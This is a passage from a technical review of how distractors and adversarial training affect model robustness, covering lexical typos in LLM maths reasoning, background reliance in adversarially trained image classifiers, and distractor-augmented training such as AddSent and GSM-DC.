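Extra attention to the wrong tokens does not always cause errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared filler such as "um" and "you know", which is a distractor, with typing errors, which damage the words of the question. With 10% of words affected, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% with swapped letters.

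Typing errors split familiar words into unusual fragments, which then receive a disproportionate share of attention. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. To find out whether it causes the errors, they restored the clean attention scores, the clean content of the tokens, or both, while the model processed the damaged text. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each change recovered on GSM8K:

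| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 |
| Content only | +56 | +25 | −27 |
| Both | +71 | +54 | +45 |

Restoring attention alone made the models less accurate, although the result for Mistral-7B could be due to chance. Correct attention to a damaged number still retrieves the wrong number. Each test used only 100 problems, so the estimates are rough. For a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoring both had no clear benefit.

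A second experiment tested whether the importance of the damaged words matters separately from how much attention they divert. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence and put typing errors either in that sentence or in the relevant part. Both versions diverted attention to the damaged words. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the errors were in the relevant part. When they were in the irrelevant sentence, it fell by only 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

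Reducing attention to unusual tokens also lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points, because the model needs the damaged words to interpret the question. Masking intrusion heads can help with distractors because the question and evidence are intact elsewhere in the input.

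## What training against small pixel changes does to reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when an attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels. In tests on ResNets and similar classifiers, it has often increased reliance on the background. An ordinary photograph can have a misleading background even when no attacker has changed it.

### Why one might expect less reliance

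A standard classifier may change its answer after pixel changes too small for a person to see. It must therefore respond to faint patterns that people do not use to recognise the object. Adversarial training penalises the use of such patterns, so it seems reasonable to expect the classifier to use the object itself instead. Some researchers had also argued that classifiers are easy to attack because they rely on spurious features. If so, a classifier that resists attacks should rely on them less.

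Adversarial training reduces sensitivity to small pixel changes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) measured this reduction in CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers. But an attacker limited to small pixel changes cannot turn water into forest, so the background remains a dependable clue throughout training. Xiao and colleagues had already found that adversarial training did not reduce the background gap.

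Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, were surprised to find that it made ResNets rely more on the background. They added random noise to either the object or the background in about 5,000 test images. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, their measure is

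$$\text{relative foreground sensitivity} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

A classifier with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.33$. If the two accuracies are swapped, it scores −0.33, meaning it depends more on the background than on the object. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest average score of any model group, far below that of standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. All models had at least 90% accuracy on the clean images, so differences in general ability were small.

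*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) compared 42 models on all ImageNet classes and also found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Neither study explained why.

### A linear model of the effect

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proposed an explanation based on linear regression. Their model has a list of features $X$, some core and some spurious, and a numerical label

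$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W.$$

The angle brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature, and $W$ is random noise. The features follow a normal distribution in which core and spurious features can be correlated. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X, \theta\rangle$, and its adversarial loss is

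$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\right].$$

The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the features, and the norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ measures its size. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change. The per-pixel limit described earlier is an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

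An attack changes the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits how large this change can be:

$$|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle| \le \lVert\delta\rVert_p\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q \le \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ is called the dual of $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$. The attacker can always find a change that reaches this limit, and can choose its sign so that the prediction moves away from the label. The largest possible error is therefore

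$$|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q.$$

In other words, an attacker limited in one norm adds $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights to every error. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c_1\,\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_q + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack and $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, only $\sigma_\theta^2$ remains, and the true weights minimise it. With an attacker, a model can lower its total loss by accepting a little more ordinary error in exchange for a smaller dual norm. Putting some weight on spurious features is one way to do this.

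### A worked example

Suppose that the label equals a core feature $x_1$, and that a spurious feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the training data. A model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ makes no error on clean data as long as $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Standard training therefore gives the same loss whether all the weight is on the core feature or half of it is on the copy. Under attack, the penalties can differ:

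| Attack | Penalty | All weight on the core feature | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon$ × largest weight | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon$ × square root of the sum of squared weights | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ × sum of the absolute weights | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

When all the weight is on the core feature, an $\ell_2$ attacker can move that feature, and therefore the prediction, by $\epsilon$. When the weight is split evenly, with 0.5 on each of two features, an attacker who moves both equally can move each by only $0.71\epsilon$, so the prediction also moves by $0.71\epsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move both features by the full $\epsilon$, so the prediction still moves by $\epsilon$ and splitting the weight gives no protection.

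The result for $\ell_\infty$ changes if the features have different scales. If $x_2 = s\,x_1$ with $s$ above 1, a weight of $1/s$ on the spurious feature alone predicts the label exactly, with a penalty of $\epsilon/s$. With $s = 2$, that is $0.5\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, and any weight on the core feature would raise it. $\ell_\infty$ training therefore puts all the weight on the spurious feature. If $s$ is below 1, it puts all the weight on the core feature. $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training use both features at either scale.

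The scale of a background feature in a photograph corresponds roughly to how much an attacker would have to change the pixels to make the background suggest a different class.

None of this does harm while the copy holds. The next table gives the mean squared error after the copy breaks. The label has a variance of 1, so always guessing its average would give an error of 1.

| Weights after training | Copy holds | Spurious feature becomes unrelated | Spurious feature reverses its sign |
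|---|---|---|---|
| All on the core feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All on the spurious feature | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An exact copy simplifies the arithmetic but leaves standard training with no unique best solution. If the copy is noisy, standard training puts all the weight on the core feature, because any weight on the copy adds error. $\ell_2$ adversarial training still puts some weight on the copy if the noise is small compared with $\epsilon$, because doing so reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

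Moayeri and colleagues solved a larger version numerically, with two core features and three spurious ones. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it grew only after the researchers scaled up the spurious features. When they then weakened the correlation between the core and spurious features, the loss rose more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

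The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of a bird pasted onto a background, but not of a spurious feature such as the colour of the whole image. The theory also describes a linear model with unlimited data, so it shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, but not by how much in a deep network.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained ResNets

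Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on real classifiers, using 20 publicly available models adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were ResNet-18s and half were ResNet-50s. For each design, the models covered five sizes of $\ell_2$ attack and five of $\ell_\infty$ attack. The researchers compared them with a standard model of each design.

On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had larger background gaps than the standard models, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. The difference is clearer when each gap is divided by the model's accuracy with same-class backgrounds. The ResNet-50 trained against the largest $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of that accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

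For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new final layer on each fixed network, then compared accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds and birds with the opposite ones. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had larger accuracy gaps than the standard model of the same design. In both tests, the gaps mostly grew with the size of the attack used in training.

In the Waterbirds test, the adversarial training used ImageNet, before the models were trained or tested on any Waterbirds images. The result therefore concerns the features that this training leaves available to a new classifier. It does not show what would happen if a whole network were adversarially trained on Waterbirds images.

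Lower general accuracy could explain part of the larger gaps. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.8% to as little as 54.5%. Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate classifiers tend to have larger background gaps even without adversarial training. A fairer test would compare models of similar accuracy, such as the ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1 (70.4%) and the standard ResNet-18 (69.8%). But a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose, which makes its absolute gap smaller.

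In the noise tests with ten broad classes, models trained against larger attacks relied less on the object under both norms. With all thousand ImageNet classes, this happened only under $\ell_2$. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the spurious features explains the difference. When there are many similar classes, a small change to a background may be enough to suggest the wrong one, so backgrounds give less protection against an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They did not measure this scale directly.

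Other designs gave broadly similar results. After training against the largest $\ell_2$ attacks, a wider version of ResNet-50 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart. Five more designs, including DenseNet and VGG, also relied more on spurious features after $\ell_2$ training. But for the wide ResNet, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce spurious reliance in some cases. The linear model does not explain this reduction, because its standard solution already gives spurious features no weight.

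### ObjectNet compared with corrupted images

If adversarially trained models do worse on new images because they rely on backgrounds, the drop should appear when backgrounds change but not when the whole image is degraded. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with two data sets. ObjectNet shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruption to ImageNet photographs, which degrades both the object and the background but keeps each object against its original background.

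Because adversarial training lowers accuracy everywhere, the researchers divided each model's accuracy on the new images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This ratio was about the same in all the models for ImageNet-C, but it was lower in the adversarially trained ones for ObjectNet. The researchers concluded that the extra loss on ObjectNet came from greater reliance on spurious features.

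This contrast is weaker evidence than the background swaps because the unusual angles in ObjectNet could account for some of the loss, and the ratio may not fully correct for lower accuracy. For example, if accuracy on ObjectNet were always 35 points below accuracy on ImageNet, a model that fell from 75% to 55% on ImageNet would fall from 40% to 20% on ObjectNet. Its ratio would drop from 0.53 to 0.36 even if its use of backgrounds did not change.

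Two larger comparisons support this concern. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicts accuracy on ObjectNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reported that results on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-C closely follow clean accuracy. A better control would therefore compare each adversarially trained model's ObjectNet accuracy with that expected of a standard model equally accurate on ImageNet.

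### Spurious features can help against attacks

The linear model also implies that a spurious feature should make a classifier harder to attack, as long as the feature still correlates with the label. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tinted most images of five classes slightly red and most images of the other five slightly green, then trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way. The test images had the same tints.

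The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifier was under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest match was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. In a similar test with real backgrounds, the researchers trained models further on ImageNet-9 images with either same-class or random backgrounds, and tested each on the same kind of image. Same-class backgrounds raised accuracy in every model, and in nearly all of them the gain was larger under attack than on clean images.

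These results support the proposed explanation, since a model that uses the background has an extra clue that the attacker must also overcome. They also count against the idea that spurious features always make a classifier easy to attack. Some faint spurious patterns may still make it easier to attack, while large and stable ones such as backgrounds make it harder.

### An independent test with generated backgrounds

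The studies by Moayeri, Singla and their colleagues share authors, so a test by another group is useful. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, kept the object in each photograph and used an image generator to replace the rest. Some new backgrounds followed a caption of the original scene, while others were vividly coloured or textured. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images for ResNet-50 models trained in the standard way or against the smallest and largest attacks in the study:

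| Training | Original (%) | Background from caption (%) | Coloured (%) | Textured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, smallest attack | 95.2 | 87.9 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, largest attack | 72.4 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| $\ell_2$, smallest attack | 94.3 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 64.9 |
| $\ell_2$, largest attack | 70.8 | 65.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |

Coloured backgrounds lowered accuracy by 10.3 points for the standard model and by 27.1 points for the model trained against the smallest $\ell_2$ attacks. The accuracy of these two models differs by only about 4 points on the original photographs, so lower general accuracy explains little of the difference. With backgrounds that matched the original scene, the adversarially trained models lost 4.5–7.7 points and the standard model lost 4.6.

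Malik and colleagues' choice of photographs may favour the standard model. They kept images that a group of standard classifiers, including ResNet-50, mostly got right, and none of those classifiers was adversarially trained. Vivid colours and textures are also unlike most training backgrounds, so a model might fail on them because it is sensitive to unfamiliar patterns, even if it does not rely on the usual background as a clue.

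They also searched for backgrounds that would make the standard ResNet-50 fail. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models got 10.7–18.1% right. This gap does not show that adversarial training protects against harmful backgrounds, because the other six standard classifiers, which the search also did not target, got 14–32% right on the same images.

### When $\ell_\infty$ training can reduce reliance

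In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang argued that the trade-off is not universal. They found that training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on spurious features when the training data are only moderately biased, or when the data are strongly biased but the core feature is easy to learn.

Their model has two classes and, in its main version, two features. The core feature always points to the correct class, but it varies randomly enough that some examples look like the other class. The spurious feature points to the correct class with probability $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 0.5$ it is useless, and at 0.95 it matches the label as often as the background does in the Waterbirds training set. Each feature also has a separability, which measures the distance between its values for the two classes relative to their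 random spread.

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the model does, which makes the result hard to calculate. Wang and colleagues therefore split the process into two stages:

1. They train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. They move every training example a fixed distance in the direction that most harms this classifier, then train a second classifier on the altered data.

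The test compares the two classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. If the second classifier does better, the perturbations have reduced the harm from relying on that feature.

A simplified calculation shows why $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can help. Suppose that the core feature averages $\mu_1$ in the direction of the correct class. The spurious feature has strength $\mu_2$ but sometimes points the wrong way, so it averages only $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts the same $\epsilon$ from both averages, which removes a larger share of the weaker one. In a linear classifier that minimises squared error, the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core feature changes in proportion to the ratio of these averages. With $\mu_2 = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

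| Data | Core average | Spurious average | Spurious average divided by core average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias ($\zeta = 0.6$, $\mu_1 = 1$) | 1 → 0.9 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.22 |
| Strong bias ($\zeta = 0.95$, $\mu_1 = 1$) | 1 → 0.9 | 1.35 → 1.25 | 1.35 → 1.39 |
| Strong bias, easy core feature ($\zeta = 0.95$, $\mu_1 = 3$) | 3 → 2.9 | 1.35 → 1.25 | 0.45 → 0.43 |

Reliance on spurious features falls in the first and third cases and rises in the second. An $\ell_2$ attack instead moves each feature in proportion to the first classifier's weight on it, so it weakens most the feature that classifier uses most, which may be the core feature. Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement under $\ell_2$ attacks in their experiments.

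When the spurious feature is both easier to learn and strongly tied to the label, their results agree with the earlier theory that $\ell_\infty$ training increases reliance on it. The two models differ mainly in how standard training treats spurious features. In the regression model, the other features add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide, so standard training gives spurious features no weight and adversarial training has nothing to reduce. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the core feature leaves the label of some examples uncertain, so standard training also uses the spurious feature, and adversarial training can reduce that use. This could explain why the wide ResNets seemed to rely less on backgrounds after $\ell_\infty$ training, though nobody has tested that explanation.

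Wang and colleagues checked their calculations on synthetic data with two features. They also ran ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every training step, and found the same general pattern. All these experiments used linear classifiers, for which a single attack step finds the worst possible change. This is not true of deep networks.

The main calculations also use a very small perturbation, 0.01, on features whose class averages lie between 0.5 and 3 from zero. They show the direction of the effect, but not whether it would be large enough to matter in practice. A developer also can't easily use the result to predict what will happen with photographs, because that would require measuring how separable a bird is compared with the water behind it, which Wang and colleagues describe as difficult for real data.

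### Vision transformers, CLIP and vision-language models

No published study appears to test whether adversarial training changes background reliance in vision transformers, CLIP encoders or current vision-language models. Existing studies of these models examine either adversarial training or background reliance, but not both.

For vision transformers, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) used corrupted images, sketches, unusual renderings and images with conflicting shapes and textures, but none with swapped backgrounds. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) found that a form of adversarial training raised accuracy on five data sets that differ from the training data, so transformers may not behave like ResNets. However, accuracy on such data sets can rise for many reasons, so this result does not show that the model relied less on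 backgrounds.

Work on adversarially trained CLIP encoders has mostly measured abilities other than ignoring backgrounds. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that one such encoder averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 35.1% under attack across 14 data sets. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially trained encoders were better than the originals at judging which images look alike. Neither result separates the effect of the object from that of the background, so an encoder could judge similarity well partly by comparing backgrounds.

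Standard CLIP models rely on backgrounds, and adversarial training could reduce or increase that reliance. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), an unmodified CLIP model classified 75.3% of Waterbirds images correctly on average, but only 47.2% in the worst group. Singla and colleagues also found that CLIP's transformers were highly susceptible to spurious features.

A test of adversarially trained encoders would need to measure more than how much accuracy they lose on new backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene. A standard CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. They then blocked the model's attention to one region of each image at a time to find which most affected its answer. By this measure, the background drove only 15.6% of the errors.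 In 43.7% of the errors, the model used the object but mistook it for a similar one, such as a chimpanzee for a siamang.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and the related SigLIP, none adversarially trained. Repeating their analysis on an encoder before and after adversarial training would show whether any extra errors come from the background or from a weaker ability to tell similar objects apart. For a vision-language model, researchers would also have to check whether the language model that receives the encoder's output corrects those errors or adds new ones.

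## Training on a fixed set of distractors

Adversarial training with small pixel changes leaves out most of the irrelevant content a model will encounter in use. A more direct remedy is to add distractors to the training examples while keeping the correct answers unchanged. The simplest version uses static distractors, which developers write once, before training. This usually makes the model much more robust to similar distractors, but the model may learn to recognise them by a superficial feature instead of judging whether a text answers the question.

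### How AddSent makes a distracting sentence

According to Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, the first to test reading comprehension systems with adversarial examples were Jia and Liang. They used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their method, AddSent, turns a question into a statement that looks like an answer to it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

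1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. It has one fixed fake answer for each of 26 types, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
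4. Crowd workers correct the sentence, and others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five versions. AddSent tries each one at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the system's worst answer.

Jia and Liang measured F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. AddSent lowered the average F1 across 16 systems from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were phrases from the added sentence.

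People's F1 also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, but only 27.3% of their new errors came from the added sentence. AddSent keeps the worst result from several versions, so an ordinary slip on any one of them lowers the score. With one randomly chosen sentence instead, people scored 89.2.

### What the retrained system learned

Jia and Liang then trained one of the systems, BiDAF, from scratch on the original examples and altered copies of them. Running the whole procedure on every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences from the first three steps.

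The training raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered F1 on clean paragraphs only from 75.8 to 75.1. But it raised F1 only from 34.3 to 39.2 on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang concluded that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Both rules are shortcuts, which Ho and colleagues define as statistical patterns that let a model do well on a task without learning everything the task should require. The last sentence of every altered training example was the distractor, so the system could ignore it without comparing its meaning with the question.

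The system can't have ignored the last sentence of every paragraph, however, because it would have missed answers that appear there in clean paragraphs. It probably combined position with other cues, such as the familiar fake answers.

### Varying the position and the fake answer

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both shortcuts from the training data. Their version, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random position instead of always at the end, and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. If the original paragraph has five sentences, the distractor comes last only one time in six, so position is no longer a reliable sign of the distractor.

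They trained a stronger system than BiDAF, with altered examples making up 20% of the training data. The table shows its F1 on clean paragraphs and on four versions of AddSent:

| Training data | Clean | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random position | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
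| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was a more important shortcut than the fake answers. For the system trained with AddSent, moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The system trained with AddSentDiverse scored about the same on all four versions.

Wang and Bansal also tested the two changes separately. A system trained with the distractor always at the start scored 79.8 when tested with the distractor at the start and 60.2 with it at the end. Training with the distractor always in the middle gave about 74 on both tests, perhaps because the middle of a paragraph is harder to identify than its first or last sentence. When they randomised the position but kept the fixed fake answers, testing with new fake answers lowered F1 by 3.7 points.

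AddSent also relies on opposites such as "domestic" and "foreign", which a system may not recognise as different in meaning. Wang and Bansal therefore marked words in the question that had a synonym or an opposite in the paragraph, and vice versa. The marks raised F1 on AddSent by about 2 points with or without training on distractors, although Wang and Bansal concluded that they improve robustness only in combination with that training. On clean paragraphs, the combination recovered the one point of F1 lost by training on distractors alone.

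Nearly two thirds of the final system's remaining errors on AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor, so the training had removed most of the harm from this kind of sentence. But all four test versions, like the training data, use statements built from an altered question. The results show that removing two shortcuts helps in tests that expose those two, but they don't show how the system would handle other kinds of irrelevant sentences.

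### Training on one attack or several

Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, tested whether training on one attack protects against others. They used RACE, a set of exam passages with four answer options per question, and altered it in four ways:

- A version of AddSent inserts two altered statements at random positions, each with one of the question's wrong options as its fake answer.
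- Another attack swaps letters in important words, which damages the input instead of adding to it.
- A third replaces the wrong options with phrases copied from the passage.
- The last replaces them with new wrong options from a language model.

For each attack, Si and colleagues altered a quarter of the training examples and added them to the original data. They also trained on all four attacks together. The table gives the accuracy of the model they trained, RoBERTa, in percent:

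| Test | Original training | + Added statements | + Swapped letters | + Copied options | + Generated options | + All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Added statements | 62.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Swapped letters | 69.4 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Copied options | 48.8 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 89.9 |
| Generated options | 68.9 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

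Training on a single attack always helped against that attack. On the other attacks, it lowered accuracy in 8 of 12 cases and raised it in 4. The largest of these gains came from training on copied options, which raised accuracy on added statements from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that this training made the model rely less on matching words.

Training on all four attacks raised accuracy on all four tests. It also used four times as many altered examples as training on one attack, so the variety of attacks may not explain the whole advantage. The training included every attack in the tests, so the result does not show robustness to new attacks.

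In a further test, Si and colleagues inserted a sentence made of the question and its correct answer, which should make the question easier. The model with ordinary training got 95.8% right, but the model trained on added statements got 19.7% and the one trained on all four attacks got 11.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The two models trained on attacks had apparently learned another shortcut, rejecting any option that appears in a sentence resembling the question, even when that sentence gives the correct answer.

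The replacement options introduced their own cues to the correct answer. Si and colleagues trained and tested models on the four options without the passage or question. The models chose correctly 39.8% of the time with the original options, 73.8% with copied ones and 83.7% with generated ones. Much of the improvement on these tests could therefore come from recognising how the wrong options look.

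### GSM-DC: controlling the number of distractors

GSM-DC, a newer set of synthetic maths problems by Yang and colleagues, gives researchers closer control over the distractors. Each problem starts as a graph in which nodes are quantities and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. A program finds the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then turns unused nodes into distractors. A distractor may depend on quantities in the chain, but nothing in the chain depends on a distractor, so the answer stays the same. The program then writes the problem from sentence templates and shuffles the distractors in with the relevant sentences.

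In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, and the task is to find the number of Meat Markets. Since $3 + 1 = 4$ and $4 \times 4 = 16$, the answer is 1, because GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution.

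Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on 30,000 problems that need 2 to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems. For two-step problems, "light" means at most two distractors, "medium" three or four, and "hard" five or more. They then tested the models on new problems of the same lengths and on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct:

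| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 2–15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture of the three | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Training with many distractors gave the best results in every column of the results table. On problems of familiar length, it more than doubled accuracy when distractors were present, without reducing accuracy on problems that had none. Yang and colleagues also report that models trained this way generalise best to unfamiliar problems.

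"Unfamiliar" here means only that a problem needs 16 to 22 steps. The templates, vocabulary and method of making distractors are the same as in training. The longer problems also contain few distractors, because Yang and colleagues limited the total size of each graph and a long solution uses most of that limit. At 16 steps, the light version has no distractors, the medium version has one and the hard version has two or more. The test therefore measures how well the model handles longer calculations more than how well it handles new kinds of distraction.

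Hard training raised accuracy over clean training by 5.4 points on long problems with distractors and by 2.8 points on long problems without them, so about half of the improvement appears even when the test problems contain no distractors. Light and medium training gave lower accuracy than clean training on both kinds of long problems, so adding a few distractors to the training data does not necessarily help.

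The mixture's advantage over clean training also shrank quickly as problems got longer. On tests with distractors, accuracy on 16-step problems was 33.3% after training on the mixture and 22.0% after clean training. For problems of 17 to 22 steps, the averages were 12.4% and 11.7%.

Because training on hard distractors did better than training on the mixture, Yang and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of distractors matters more than their variety. But the mixture varied only the number of distractors, not their wording or how they were made, so this result does not contradict Wang and Bansal's finding that varied positions and fake answers help.

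### Fine-tuning recent models

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has had mixed results with distractors. *RAGShaper* (2026) trains agents to search for documents and answer questions from them. Removing distractors from the training data lowered the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 48.8% to 33.8%.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search system can find the texts closest to a query. They added a paraphrase of each question to the texts being searched. The paraphrase is close in meaning to the question but does not answer it, and the models often retrieved it even when instructed to retrieve the answer. Fine-tuning the models with paraphrases as examples of wrong results greatly reduced this error, with little effect on other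 tasks. The same language model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the gain may not extend to other distractors.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on a broader mixture of unrelated documents, unrelated conversations and hard distractors, but this mostly lowered scores. The reported average fell in eight of nine combinations of three models and three kinds of distractor. With random documents, for example, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 35.7 to 21.2. These averages are harmonic means, as in their benchmark results. For a DeepSeek model tested with random documents, the harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9, while the ordinary mean of the same eleven scores rose from 36.2 to 41.3. For Qwen3-4B, both averages fell.

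Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases earlier abilities. Forgetting would lower scores without distractors too, so these losses are not evidence that the models became easier to distract. Reinforcement learning on the same data, which rewarded correct answers instead of training the model to copy written ones, raised Qwen3-4B's average score with random documents from 35.7 to 38.1. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful text raised the average to about 45, calculated from the eleven individual scores, although the paper lists it as 55.5.

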